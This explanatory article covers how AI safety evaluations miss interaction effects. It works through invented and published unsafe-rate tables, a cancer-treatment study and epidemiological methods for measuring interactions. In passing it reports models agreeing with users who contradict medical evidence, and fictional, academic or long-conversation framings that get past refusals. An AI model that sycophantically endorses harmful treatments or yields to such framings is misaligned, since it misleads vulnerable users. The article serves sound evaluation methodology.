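# Interaction effects in AI safety evaluations and the limits of single-factor robustness claims

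## Safety evaluations and the factors they vary

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model responds in ways that could help someone do harm or could hurt the user. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model and publish the results in system cards. Independent testers also run their own. Most published results describe one condition at a time, giving a separate rate for each kind of harm or attack. In ordinary use, conditions occur together because every request has a subject, a wording and a place in a conversation. An interaction effect exists when the effect of one condition depends on another. For example, a model might handle fictional requests and long conversations well when each is tested separately, yet respond unsafely to a fictional request late in a long conversation.

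### The steps of an evaluation

An evaluation usually starts from a written policy on what the model must not do. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) wrote ten such policies, on subjects including misinformation, self-harm and impersonation. Software from Aymara, the company where Contreras works, turned each policy into 25 prompts. The misinformation prompts include questions such as whether NASA staged the moon landing. Twenty commercial models answered the 250 prompts.

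A judge then labeled each response as a pass or a fail. The judge in an evaluation can be a person, a program or another language model. Contreras used a language model that also gave a confidence score and a written reason, and compared its labels with human labels for some of the responses. On average, the 20 models passed 95.7 percent of the time on misinformation and 24.3 percent on privacy and impersonation.

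Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce both safe and unsafe responses. Some evaluations therefore sample several responses to each prompt. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, collected four responses to each prompt from every model tested, and had a language model grade each response separately. The grader was required to label every response safe or unsafe, even in borderline cases.

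The unsafe rate is the share of responses that the judge labels unsafe. Many developers publish the complement, under names like "harmless response rate" or "safe completion rate", so a harmless response rate of 97 percent is an unsafe rate of 3 percent.

Testing a whole conversation also requires someone to talk to the model. The AI developer Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes multi-turn tests in which policy experts first specify a user's persona, aims and tactics. Another Claude model then writes that user's messages. The judge scores the whole conversation rather than a single response, and the model under test passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout.

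### Category, framing and context

A factor is anything an evaluation varies on purpose, and its levels are the values it can take. The factor that evaluators report most often is harm category, the kind of harm that a request or situation could lead to. For example, a customer who asks how to tell a real bank email from a fake one is asking a harmless question in the fraud category.

Framing is how someone presents a request or piece of content, as distinct from its substance. "Which household cleaners should nobody mix?" can be a plain question, an item on a school worksheet, or a line for a character in a novel, and the correct answer is the same each time. Models sometimes respond differently to such versions. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, two requests for the same calculation about igniting a material common in fireworks. The model answered in full when the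 request read like a technical exercise and refused when the wording was slightly more openly malicious.

The third factor, conversational context, is whatever precedes a message, including earlier turns, documents and the output of software tools. The question "How many can I take at once?" could signal danger after a chat about sleeping pills but not after one about library books. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent, though the whole conversation can, so a judge who saw only the last message would often find nothing objectionable.

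### Factors outside the prompt

An unsafe rate also depends on factors outside the prompt, such as the model version and the software around it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio (2026) tested several variants of that OpenAI model for biological misuse. With the separate filtering programs switched off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in one benchmark. After SecureBio told OpenAI, an updated variant refused all of them. Every variant that ran with full production safeguards refused throughout. A reader therefore could not have predicted the refusal rate from the name "GPT-6.2 Astra" alone.

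The surrounding software can be as little as a page of instructions. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with no instructions through the API, the interface other companies use to build on the model. It also tested the model as it appears on the consumer site claude.ai, where a system prompt, text the operator places before each conversation, includes directions on safety. The model gave harmless responses to 94.67 percent of single-message harmful requests through the API and 99.53 percent with the claude.ai system prompt.

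The answer format and the judge are also factors. A tester may let the model write freely, or require it to pick from a list of options or fill in a table. Judges can differ in strictness, and they can also be wrong. Anthropic deliberately grades its single-message test strictly. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Many responses of this kind discouraged drug use, but the grading still flagged them for their procedural detail. A more lenient judge would have reported a lower unsafe rate for the same text.

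### Cells and marginal rates

Suppose a laboratory studies two harm categories, fraud and self-harm, under two framings, a plain question and a piece of fiction, in two contexts, the first message of a conversation and a message after twenty earlier turns. Two times two times two makes eight combinations. Each combination, with one level chosen for every factor, is a cell. The laboratory collects 100 responses in each cell and obtains these invented unsafe rates:

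| Harm category | Framing | First message | After twenty turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Plain question | 1% | 2% |
| Fraud | Fiction | 2% | 3% |
| Self-harm | Plain question | 1% | 2% |
| Self-harm | Fiction | 2% | 27% |

A marginal rate is the unsafe rate at one level of a factor, averaged over the levels of all the others. For self-harm, that means averaging the four cells in the two lower rows:

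(1 + 2 + 2 + 27) / 4 = 8 percent.

The same arithmetic gives 2 percent for fraud, 1.5 percent for plain questions and 8.5 percent for fiction. The rate is 1.5 percent for first messages and 8.5 percent for late messages. The average over all eight cells is 5 percent, which could appear in a system card as a harmless response rate of 95 percent. The model fails more than a quarter of the time in one cell, even though every marginal rate is below 9 percent.

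The calculation gives every cell equal weight, but few test sets do. If the laboratory had collected only 10 responses in the worst cell, with 3 of them unsafe, and had then pooled all its self-harm responses, it would have counted 8 unsafe responses out of 310, or about 2.6 percent. The published number would have changed only because the mix of prompts had changed, since the model would be just as likely to fail in that cell as before.

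### Results for one factor at a time

A single-factor robustness claim is a statement that a model is safe across the levels of one factor, made without testing how that factor combines with others. In the invented example, a laboratory that tested fiction only on fraud requests sent as first messages would have found an unsafe rate of 2 percent, against 1 percent for plain questions. If it concluded that "the model is robust to fictional framing", it would be making a single-factor claim. The 2 percent is correct for the one cell tested, but the claim also covers three other cells that contain fiction, one of which has an unsafe rate of 27 percent.

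System cards rarely make this claim outright, but they present results in a way that makes it easy to infer. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult conversations taken from real use and reported a safe completion rate for each harm category. It summarized its safety evaluations by calling the model "on par with or better than GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor. The tests compared results by harm category and model. Framing and conversation length also differed between conversations, but OpenAI does not break down the category rates by either. An earlier OpenAI table, for the smaller gpt-5.5-instant, also varies only the harm category and the model, with scores of 0.934 for violent illicit behavior, 0.827 for hate and 0.703 for gore, where higher is better.

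A category's average can improve while part of the category gets worse. If a new model reduced three of the self-harm cells in the invented table to zero but raised the worst one from 27 to 30 percent, the marginal rate for self-harm would fall from 8 to 7.5 percent, and a table by category would show progress.

OpenAI also reports results by type of attack. Its card includes two tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. One uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. The other uses automated attackers that adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every one of a given number of attempts. GPT-6 Astra improved on earlier models in both. The tests differ in scoring as well as in the number of turns, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the effect of a longer conversation.

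Anthropic's single-message test covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, and its main result is a single figure, the 94.67 percent harmless rate on the API given earlier. The areas and languages make 112 combinations. If each had the same number of messages, the model could fail every time in five of them, succeed every time in the rest, and still score above 95 percent. Nothing in the card suggests a pattern that extreme, but failures did cluster. Most of the shortfall against Claude Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model, came from questions about illegal substances.

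The same card gives more detail on suicide and self-harm, where Anthropic reports results both by type of conversation and by surrounding software. On the API, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.30 percent on single messages and 60 percent, give or take 14 points, on whole conversations. On claude.ai it scored 100 and 94 percent. The two tests use different material and different grading, so conversation length can't be assumed to explain the whole drop from 99 to 60. The API and claude.ai can still be compared within each test, and claude.ai scored 0.7 points higher on single messages and 34 points higher on conversations. Those gaps differ partly because single messages had almost no room to improve. Even so, a reader who saw only the single-message results would have concluded that the system prompt hardly matters for self-harm.

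This card describes the effects of framing mostly without numbers. Anthropic's reviewers found the model slightly more willing than its predecessor to adopt an extremist persona when a request looked like academic or historical work. In child safety testing, the model generally recognized risk behind academic or protective framings, but in some multi-turn conversations, mostly on the API, it accepted the framing and gave more specific detail than it should have. The child safety finding involves the harm category, the framing, the multi-turn context and the use of the API together. The card gives no rate for this combination, so the failure could have occurred in one conversation in ten or one in a thousand.

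The way a tester builds a category can also introduce an unreported second factor. Contreras used the prompt-writing software's default instructions for most of the ten policies, but used longer ones for sexual content. These ruled out fictional and narrative prompts and asked for framings such as "for educational purposes". A difference in score between that category and another may therefore come from the subject, the framings, or both.

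Testers disagree about which factors to report separately. Anthropic reports single messages and conversations separately, which is useful because a new model's results can change differently on each. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on single messages, mainly about illegal substances. In conversations, it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. The testing company Gray Swan's public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* instead combines single-turn and multi-turn attacks into one figure per hazard. For help with chemical weapons, the chance that the safeguards break within one attempt is 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures help someone choose between the two models, but they don't show whether either is much weaker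 in long exchanges than in short ones.

Developers know that their tests cover a limited range of conditions. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a note to the card's section on alignment, which covers whether the model itself acts as its developers intend. In the note, OpenAI warned that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution applies to a table of harm categories or a pair of jailbreak tests. A model may do well on each harm category, framing and conversation length when each factor is tested on its own, but those results don't establish that it is reliable under combinations that nobody tested.

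## What an interaction is and how it depends on the scale

In the invented table of unsafe rates for fraud and self-harm, fictional framing raises the unsafe rate for a self-harm request at the start of a conversation from 1 to 2 percent, an increase of one percentage point. After twenty turns, it raises the rate from 2 to 27 percent, an increase of 25 points. The difference between the two increases, 24 points, is the size of the interaction between framing and context for self-harm.

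### A difference of differences

Epidemiologists have long used this measure to study how exposures such as smoking and asbestos combine to cause disease. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, give the general formula for two factors with two levels each. Let p stand for the rate in a cell. Its first subscript is 1 if the first condition is present and 0 if it is absent, and its second subscript does the same for the second condition. The interaction is

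p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀.

For self-harm, that is 27 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 24 points. The result is zero when two conditions together raise the rate by the sum of what each adds alone. The order of the factors doesn't matter. A long conversation raises the rate by 1 point for plain questions and by 25 points for fiction, which is again a difference of 24.

With three factors, the same calculation is done at each level of the third factor, and one result is subtracted from the other. If the third subscript is 1 for self-harm and 0 for fraud, the three-factor interaction is

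(p₁₁₁ − p₁₀₁ − p₀₁₁ + p₀₀₁) − (p₁₁₀ − p₁₀₀ − p₀₁₀ + p₀₀₀).

The fraud cells give 3 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 0, so the three-factor interaction is 24 − 0 = 24 points. A tester who combined fiction with long conversations only for fraud would find no interaction.

The rates also set a lower limit on how many failures need both conditions. Of the 27 unsafe responses per 100 late, fictional self-harm requests, at most 2 + 2 = 4 could also have occurred with fiction alone or with a long conversation alone. At least 23 are therefore unsafe only because the two conditions occur together. VanderWeele and Knol give the general rule that if p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ is above zero, and nothing else that affects the outcome differs between the cells, some cases must fail under the combination but under neither condition alone.

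### A study of questions about cancer treatment

Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026), in *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, ran a real experiment with the same layout of three factors with two levels each. They tested 14 models on questions about 30 treatments. Half were alternative therapies, such as colloidal silver and alkaline water, and half were standard ones, such as chemotherapy and mastectomy.

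The user's wording was either positive or negative about the treatment. The first message, for example, asked what the model knew about the treatment "being effective" or "being ineffective" against cancer. In the next four messages, the user told a story about a friend, asked the model to confirm a decision, thanked it for a recommendation and requested promotional content for a blog. The model received all five messages in one conversation in the multi-turn format, but separately and with no memory of the others in the single-turn format. Kouzy and colleagues scored the five answers together in both formats and called each set a conversation.

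OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored each conversation out of 12 on criteria such as accuracy and safety advice. A conversation counted as unsafe if it scored 5 or less or contained a critical failure, which nearly always meant promotional content. To check the judge, two medically trained annotators scored 88 pilot conversations. The judge agreed with at least one annotator 77 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the part of the score, but matching either of two people is easier than matching their final decision. Its overall label matched the final human label in 72.7 percent of conversations. The judge was also more lenient, rating 61 of the 88 conversations as strong, compared with 42 under the human labels, so the true unsafe rates are probably higher than the published ones. Only 2 of the 88 were unsafe by the human labels, which is too few to show how reliably the judge recognizes unsafe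 conversations.

Kouzy and colleagues planned 1,680 conversations, 120 per model, but excluded 408 because at least one response failed or broke off. The remaining 1,272 are spread fairly evenly over the treatment types, wordings and formats, but not over the models. Only 38 remain for DeepSeek's model and 29 for Alibaba's.

In total, 125 conversations (9.8 percent) were unsafe. The rate by vendor ranged from 1.8 percent for Anthropic's two models to 36.8 percent for DeepSeek's one. Google's small Gemma 3 4B had a rate of 35.6 percent. It and DeepSeek's model accounted for 56 of the 125 unsafe conversations, so the averages over all 14 models depend heavily on these two. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study is more useful as an example of interactions than as a guide to current models.

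### A crossover interaction

The unsafe rates for each combination of treatment and wording were:

| Treatment | Positive wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative | 50 of 324 (15.4%) | 5 of 319 (1.6%) |
| Standard | 27 of 309 (8.7%) | 43 of 320 (13.4%) |

Positive wording raised the unsafe rate by 13.9 points for alternative therapies and lowered it by 4.7 points for standard ones. This is a crossover interaction, in which the direction of one factor's effect depends on the level of another factor. The two effects differ by 18.6 points.

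The marginal rates for wording don't show the reversal. Across both kinds of treatment, 77 of 633 positively worded conversations were unsafe (12.2 percent), compared with 48 of 639 negatively worded ones (7.5 percent). A developer who saw only those two rates might conclude that enthusiastic users get worse answers, and add safeguards for them. Those safeguards would not help a patient who doubts chemotherapy, even though 13.4 percent of the conversations that questioned a standard treatment were unsafe. If the two effects had been equal in size, they would have canceled out, and wording would have seemed not to matter.

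Kouzy and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models' tendency to agree with users. The two cells with the highest rates are those in which the user contradicts the medical evidence, either by promoting an alternative therapy or by questioning a standard one. The researchers call this evidence-misaligned framing. Their main result is that 14.4 percent of misaligned conversations were unsafe, compared with 5.1 percent of aligned ones. This 9.3-point gap is half of the 18.6-point interaction because it is calculated from the same four cells, averaged in pairs. The main result about framing is therefore an interaction between treatment type and wording.

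The evidence is stronger for the alternative-therapy half of the crossover than for the standard-therapy half. If wording had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one for alternative therapies would appear less than once in 1,000 times (P < .001), and one at least as large as the gap for standard therapies would appear about 6 times in 100 (P = .06). Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only when P is below .05.

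The crossover as a whole can still be statistically significant. VanderWeele and Knol describe a test that uses a 90 percent confidence interval, a range of plausible values, for each of the two effects. If one interval lies entirely above zero and the other entirely below, the crossover is significant at the 5 percent level. Kouzy and colleagues did not run this test, but it can be calculated from their counts. The interval for the effect of positive wording is 10.4 to 17.4 points for alternative therapies and −8.8 to −0.6 points for standard ones, so the crossover is narrowly significant. However, the calculation treats all conversations as independent, and conversations with the same model tend to resemble each other. Accounting for that could easily extend the interval for standard therapies past zero.

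*Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) describes crossovers as relatively rare in medicine but usually of considerable interest. In one of its examples, women of normal weight who had used a certain hormone replacement therapy had 1.54 times the endometrial cancer risk of those who had never used it. Among obese women, users had 0.67 times the risk of those who had never used it.

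### Odds and odds ratios

Many safety studies measure effects in odds instead of percentage points. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. *What are the odds you will read this article?* gives the example of a fair die, which shows a six with probability 1/6. The odds of a six are 1/6 divided by 5/6, or 0.2. If 20 responses in 100 are unsafe, the odds of an unsafe response are 20/80, or 0.25. A 50 percent chance has odds of 1, and odds have no upper limit.

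An odds ratio is the odds under one condition divided by the odds under another. If fiction raised an unsafe rate from 20 to 50 percent, the odds would go from 0.25 to 1, and the odds ratio would be 4. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. For rare events, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the rates, so a rise from 1 to 2 percent has an odds ratio of 2.02. For common events, the two ratios differ widely. A rise from 50 to 90 percent multiplies the rate by 1.8 but the odds by 9, so reading the 9 as "nine times as likely" greatly overstates the effect.

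On this scale, an interaction is a ratio of odds ratios. In the invented self-harm cells, the odds ratio for fiction is 2.0 in first messages and 18.1 after twenty turns. The second is about 9 times the first, and a ratio of 1 would mean no interaction.

Researchers usually estimate this ratio with logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts the logarithm of the odds. For two conditions x and z, each coded 1 if present and 0 if absent, the model is

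ln(odds) = a + bx + cz + dxz.

The number a is the log-odds when both conditions are absent, while b and c are the effects of each condition alone. The product xz equals 1 only when both are present, so d measures what the combination adds beyond b and c. Because adding logarithms multiplies the original numbers, the exponentials of b and c are the odds ratios for each condition alone, and the exponential of d is the ratio of odds ratios. If d is zero, the odds ratio for both conditions together is the product of the two separate odds ratios.

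A model with three factors has a product term for each pair and one for all three. Interactions among three factors are hard to interpret, and Berrington de González and Cox recommend looking at the pairs to find their source. They discuss a study of oral cancer in Indian men, in which the odds ratios were 2.5 for smoking, 9.3 for chewing tobacco and 2.6 for alcohol. If these odds ratios had multiplied, men with all three habits would have had an odds ratio of about 58, but the study found 16. Most of the shortfall came from smoking and chewing, which together had an odds ratio of 8.5, while multiplication predicts 22.7. Chewing and alcohol combined almost exactly as multiplication predicts.

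### One result on two scales

The choice of scale can change the conclusion. Kouzy and colleagues also compared misaligned and aligned framing within each conversation format:

| Format | Misaligned | Aligned | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 66 of 312 (21.2%) | 25 of 305 (8.2%) | 13.0 points | 3.0 |
| Multi-turn | 27 of 332 (8.1%) | 7 of 323 (2.2%) | 6.0 points | 4.0 |

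Misaligned framing had a larger effect in single-turn conversations when measured in points, but a smaller one when measured as an odds ratio. Misaligned framing already combines treatment type with wording, so its interaction with format involves all three factors.

The disagreement arises because "no interaction" is defined differently on each scale. The safest cell, aligned and multi-turn, has a rate of 2.2 percent. Misaligned framing alone adds 6 percentage points, and so does the single-turn format alone. If the effects added up, the rate with both would be 14.2 percent. If the odds ratios multiplied, it would be 26.3 percent. The observed rate is 21.2 percent, so the interaction is positive on the additive scale and negative on the odds-ratio scale.

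Kouzy and colleagues tested the interaction only on the odds scale and found no significant effect (P = .57). They did not test it on the additive scale, but the counts in the table are enough to do so. The interaction is 21.2 − 8.1 − 8.2 + 2.2, which is 7.0 points when calculated from the unrounded percentages. Its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary between repetitions of the study, is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/n over the four cells, or 3.3 points. This gives a 95 percent interval from 0.6 to 13.4 points and a P value of about .03. Testing the same counts on the odds scale reproduces the published P value of .57.

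The additive result is weaker than it looks because the calculation ignores clustering by model. When Kouzy and colleagues allowed for clustering in their main comparison, the 95 percent interval for the odds ratio widened from 2.1–4.8 to 1.3–7.0. If the standard error doubled here too, the interaction would no longer be distinguishable from zero. The counts are also too small to establish that some conversations fail only under the combination, since p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ is 4.8 points with an interval from −1.4 to 11.0, which includes zero.

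The lack of a significant interaction on the odds scale is weak evidence that the odds ratios are equal. The multi-turn odds ratio could plausibly be 0.5 to 3.5 times the single-turn one. One of the four cells contains only 7 unsafe conversations, so any ratio calculated from it is imprecise.

The script may also have affected the single-turn rates. A message thanking the model for its recommendation makes little sense without a prior conversation, and Kouzy and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made single-turn prompts harder to answer safely.

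### Which interactions a change of scale can remove

Changes of scale cause the same problem outside statistics. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100-kilometer drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, though both are increases of 10 km/h. The same two changes therefore show an interaction when measured in travel time but not when measured in speed.

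Statisticians call an interaction removable if some change of scale makes the effects additive. The new scale must keep the rates in the same order, as odds do. Kouzy and colleagues' interaction between framing and format is removable because it is positive in percentage points and negative in log-odds, so it would be zero on a suitable scale between the two.

In a crossover interaction, the effects don't add up on any scale that keeps rates in order. If they did, positive wording would change the result by the same amount, and so in the same direction, for both kinds of treatment. But positive wording raised the unsafe rate for alternative therapies and lowered it for standard ones, and any scale that keeps rates in order preserves those directions. For example, the odds ratio for positive wording is above 1 for alternative therapies (11.5) and below 1 for standard ones (0.62).

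A reader who checks the effect of only one of the two factors can easily miss a crossover. Suppose fiction raises an unsafe rate from 10 to 20 percent in first messages but lowers it from 30 to 25 percent in late ones. The effect of fiction reverses, but the effect of conversation length does not, because late messages have higher rates with or without fiction. Wagenmakers and colleagues plot each kind of interaction twice, once with each factor on the horizontal axis, and in one of their examples the lines cross in only one of the two plots.

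They give a separate label, "borderline nonremovable", to interactions in which a factor has no effect at one level of another factor. In theory, no change of scale can remove these either, but it is hard to show that an effect is exactly zero, especially when rates are already near 0 or 100 percent and have little room to change. For example, a framing that seems harmless in a category with almost no unsafe responses may have an effect too small for the test to detect.

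Removable interactions can still be real and important. The rates of 1, 2, 2 and 27 percent in the invented self-harm cells don't cross over, so some scale would remove the interaction. But that scale would have to treat a rise from 2 to 27 percent as equal to a rise from 1 to 2 percent, and no one concerned with safety would use it. Berrington de González and Cox similarly note that taking the cube root of an outcome may make effects additive, but is probably a poor basis for interpretation unless the outcome is a volume. They also warn that researchers who accepted only crossovers as interactions would overlook important ones.

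Researchers often overlook the distinction between removable and nonremovable interactions. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of a psychology journal and classed only four as nonremovable. When they showed examples to 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty, four recognized that the conclusion from a removable interaction depended on the scale.

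VanderWeele and Knol point out that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one scale. The invented fraud cells, at 1, 2, 2 and 3 percent, have no interaction in percentage points, but their ratio of odds ratios is 0.75. Saying only that two factors interact therefore adds little to saying that both have an effect. The claim becomes informative once it specifies a scale or reports a crossover.

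### Choosing a scale

The additive scale is more useful for reducing the number of people harmed. If a developer could remove the effect of misaligned framing in only 1,000 conversations, then at Kouzy and colleagues' rates this would prevent about 130 unsafe conversations if all 1,000 were single-turn and about 60 if all were multi-turn. The odds ratio is higher for multi-turn conversations (4.0) than for single-turn ones (3.0), so a developer who relied on it would choose the multi-turn conversations and prevent less harm.

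VanderWeele and Knol make this argument with a drug that raises the cure rate from 2 to 5 percent in one group of patients and from 4 to 9 percent in another. A hundred doses would cure three more people in the first group and five more in the second, although the ratio of cure rates is higher in the first. The same reversal occurs in real data on lung cancer. In one study, the risk was 0.11 percent for people with no exposure, 0.67 percent with asbestos alone, 0.95 percent with smoking alone and 4.5 percent with both. The interaction is about +3 percentage points on the additive scale, but it is negative on the multiplicative scale, where the ratio of odds ratios is 0.80, less than 1. Removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, although someone comparing ratios would start with nonsmokers. Thompson and Zhao (2020) recount in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological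 Interaction* that by 2007, guidelines for reporting observational studies described a consensus in favor of the additive scale for public health and clinical decisions.

Differences in percentage points also average simply, unlike odds ratios. Suppose a framing raises the unsafe rate from 10 to 50 percent in one model and from 50 to 90 percent in another. Averaging the two models' rates gives an increase from 30 to 70 percent. The difference is 40 points in each model and in the average, but the odds ratio is 9 in each model and only 5.4 for the averaged rates. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, treat simple averaging as one of the main advantages of the difference.

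The argument for using odds is that the same change in percentage points can mean more at one starting rate than at another. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of what leads language models to take unsanctioned actions, compares a rise from 1 to 5 percent with one from 50 to 54 percent. Both are rises of four percentage points, but the first multiplies the number of failures by five. On the odds scale, rises from 1 to 2, 5 to 10, 33 to 50 and 96 to 98 percent are roughly equal, because each about doubles the odds. The odds scale therefore suits a researcher who wants to compare how strongly a factor affects a very safe model and a less safe one.

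Odds ratios also give the same size of effect whether a study counts safe or unsafe responses, because swapping the two only inverts the ratio, so 4 becomes 1/4. Ratios of rates don't work this way. In the multi-turn conversations, misaligned framing multiplied the unsafe rate by 3.8 but reduced the safe rate only from 97.8 to 91.9 percent, a ratio of 0.94. A developer could make the same result look large or small by choosing which rate to publish.

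Another common argument is that odds ratios vary less between groups, which would make them easier to apply to new situations. VanderWeele and Knol cite an analysis of 125 sets of medical studies, in which effects varied significantly in 47 percent of the sets when measured as differences and in 35 percent when measured as odds ratios. They caution that tests on the two scales may differ in their power to detect variation. Wang (2022), in *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations*, disputes the theoretical arguments for the claim. An odds ratio can take any value whatever the starting rate, while a rise of 30 percentage points is impossible from a rate of 80 percent. In Wang's view, the arguments reflect this kind of mathematical independence from the starting rate and don't show that odds ratios are more stable.

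Experimental results sometimes fit neither a constant difference nor a constant odds ratio. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* describes a British trial in which ultrasound scans reduced the share of patients treated for hip problems from 97 to 68 percent when doctors' suspicion was strong. When suspicion was moderate, the share treated was 32 percent without scans and 28 percent with them. The same difference or odds ratio as under strong suspicion would have reduced the share to about 4 percent, and the same ratio of rates would have reduced it to 23 percent. Only the same ratio of rates could plausibly explain the actual figure.

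How much a removable interaction matters also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Evaluators can use an unsafe rate to measure how often a model responds harmfully, or to infer something underlying, such as how strongly the model tends to agree with users. Loftus (1978) argued in *On interpretation of interactions* that researchers who want to draw conclusions about an underlying process must first specify how it relates to the probability they measure. By that reasoning, the 7-point interaction between framing and format could matter for predicting harm without showing that the models' tendency to agree was stronger in single-turn conversations.

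If a model never fails, its odds of failure are zero, and an odds ratio that divides by zero is undefined. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a multilingual safety test, used a logistic regression that gave each model its own baseline. It had to leave out three models, including GPT-5.4, because they had no harmful outcomes, so the published odds ratios describe only the 27 models that failed at least once. An analysis of percentage-point differences would have kept all 30.

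VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting interactions on both scales, but few researchers do. In a review they cite of 75 epidemiological studies, 61 percent examined interactions and only one study reported an additive measure. They attribute this to convenience, because standard software for logistic regression prints the odds-scale result automatically. AI safety papers vary in the scales they use. *SameFact* (2026) reports its interactions in percentage points with confidence intervals, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) gives its main effects as both differences and odds ratios.

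## What testing one factor at a time can and cannot show

The number of combinations to test grows quickly as factors and levels are added. Ten harm categories, five framings and four conversational contexts make 200 combinations. One-factor-at-a-time testing starts from a fixed baseline, such as a plain question about fraud in the first message of a conversation, and changes a single factor in each test. It covers 17 combinations: the baseline, nine other categories, four other framings and three other contexts. Of the 183 untested combinations, 75 differ from the baseline in two factors and 108 differ in all three.

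A developer who finds low unsafe rates in the 17 cells may conclude that the other 183 are safe too. That conclusion depends on an assumption about how the factors combine.

### The missing premise

For framing and context, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model is safe when a plain question opens a conversation.
2. It is still safe when only the framing changes, from a plain question to fiction.
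3. It is still safe when only the context changes, so that the plain question comes after twenty turns.
4. Therefore, it is safe when a fictional request comes after twenty turns.

The three premises can be true while the conclusion is false, because the argument also depends on the premise that fiction raises the unsafe rate by no more percentage points after twenty turns than it does in a first message. This means the interaction in percentage points must be zero or negative, so that p₁₁ is at most p₁₀ + p₀₁ − p₀₀. Under this premise, if each change alone leaves the rate at or below 1 percent, both together leave it at or below 2 percent. With three changes, the limit is 3 percent, provided no change has a larger effect when the others are present.

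The premise is reasonable when each failure has a single cause. Suppose a model mishandles some requests whenever they are framed as fiction, and some requests whenever they come late in a conversation. Any request that gets an unsafe response under both conditions would then also get one under at least one condition alone, so the unsafe response rate for the combination can't exceed the sum of the two separate rates.

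A model can pass two single-factor tests and still fail when both changes are combined, if the changes disable safeguards that back each other up. For example, a model might answer carefully either because a request sounds real or because it picks up a sign of distress from the start of the conversation. Framing the request as fiction could remove the first reason, and twenty intervening turns could remove the second. Each single-factor test would leave one reason in place, so the model would pass both.

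Box (1989), in *Do Interactions Matter?*, illustrated this with a rabbit hutch that produces no young when it is empty or holds only a doe or only a buck, but produces eight when it holds both. Box found a similar pattern in an experiment at SKF, a maker of ball bearings. SKF tested two versions each of the heat treatment, the fit of the outer ring and the design of the cage, in all eight combinations. The cage made little difference, but changing the heat treatment and the ring together made the bearings last five times as long. Box thought manufacturers had probably missed this improvement for decades because most engineers varied one factor at a time.

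### Failures without an interaction in the odds

The missing premise is about percentage points, so finding no interaction on the odds scale doesn't establish it. Suppose the baseline unsafe rate is 1 percent, which is odds of 1 to 99, and two changes each multiply the odds by 10. Either change alone gives odds of 10 to 99, or about 9 percent. Both together give odds of 100 to 99, or about 50 percent. Although there is no interaction on the odds scale, the combined rate is about 33 percentage points higher than the baseline plus the two separate increases.

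Few developers would call 9 percent safe, but the same problem occurs at lower rates. Suppose a developer accepts failure rates up to 1 percent, and the baseline rate is 0.1 percent. Suppose also that fiction, a long conversation and a switch from fraud to self-harm each multiply the odds of failure by 10. Each change alone gives a rate of 0.99 percent, which passes. Any two together give 9 percent, and all three give 50 percent. The single-factor tests might also miss each change's effect, because 100 responses at a rate of 0.99 percent contain no failures about 37 percent of the time.

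In *VLTest*, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) measured something close to this in models that answer questions about images. They made small changes to the image and the text without changing the correct answer, then looked for cases where a model was right after either change alone but wrong after both. One model correctly called some donuts brown when only the shading or only the wording of the question changed, but called them yellow when both changed.

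For models that give access to their probabilities, Duan and colleagues calculated how strongly each model favored the right answer over the wrong one, on a logarithmic scale similar to log-odds. They examined about 85,000 cases in which a model passed with either change alone but failed with both. In 83.5 percent of these cases, adding the two separate effects was enough to predict the wrong answer. The other 16.5 percent involved an interaction on that scale. A model can therefore pass two single-change tests and fail the combined one simply because two moderate effects add up. The models were small and specialized, and the errors concerned accuracy rather than safety. Because the sample contains only combinations that failed, it can't be used to estimate how often combinations fail.

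### Baseline tests, marginal rates and worst levels

Evaluators can summarize single factors in several ways that support different claims. Testing one factor at a time supports claims only about the cells tested. In the 200-cell example, suppose the model has an 80 percent unsafe rate for fictional self-harm requests after twenty turns and never fails anywhere else. Testing that starts from plain questions about fraud in first messages would find no failures, because the failing cell differs from that baseline in all three factors. Only 17 of the 200 possible baselines would lead evaluators to test the failing cell.

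Marginal rates require responses from every cell. The bad cell does contribute to them, but so do many safe ones:

| Unsafe rate for | Cells averaged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The bad cell | 1 | 80% |
| Self-harm | 20 | 4% |
| Fiction | 40 | 2% |
| After twenty turns | 50 | 1.6% |
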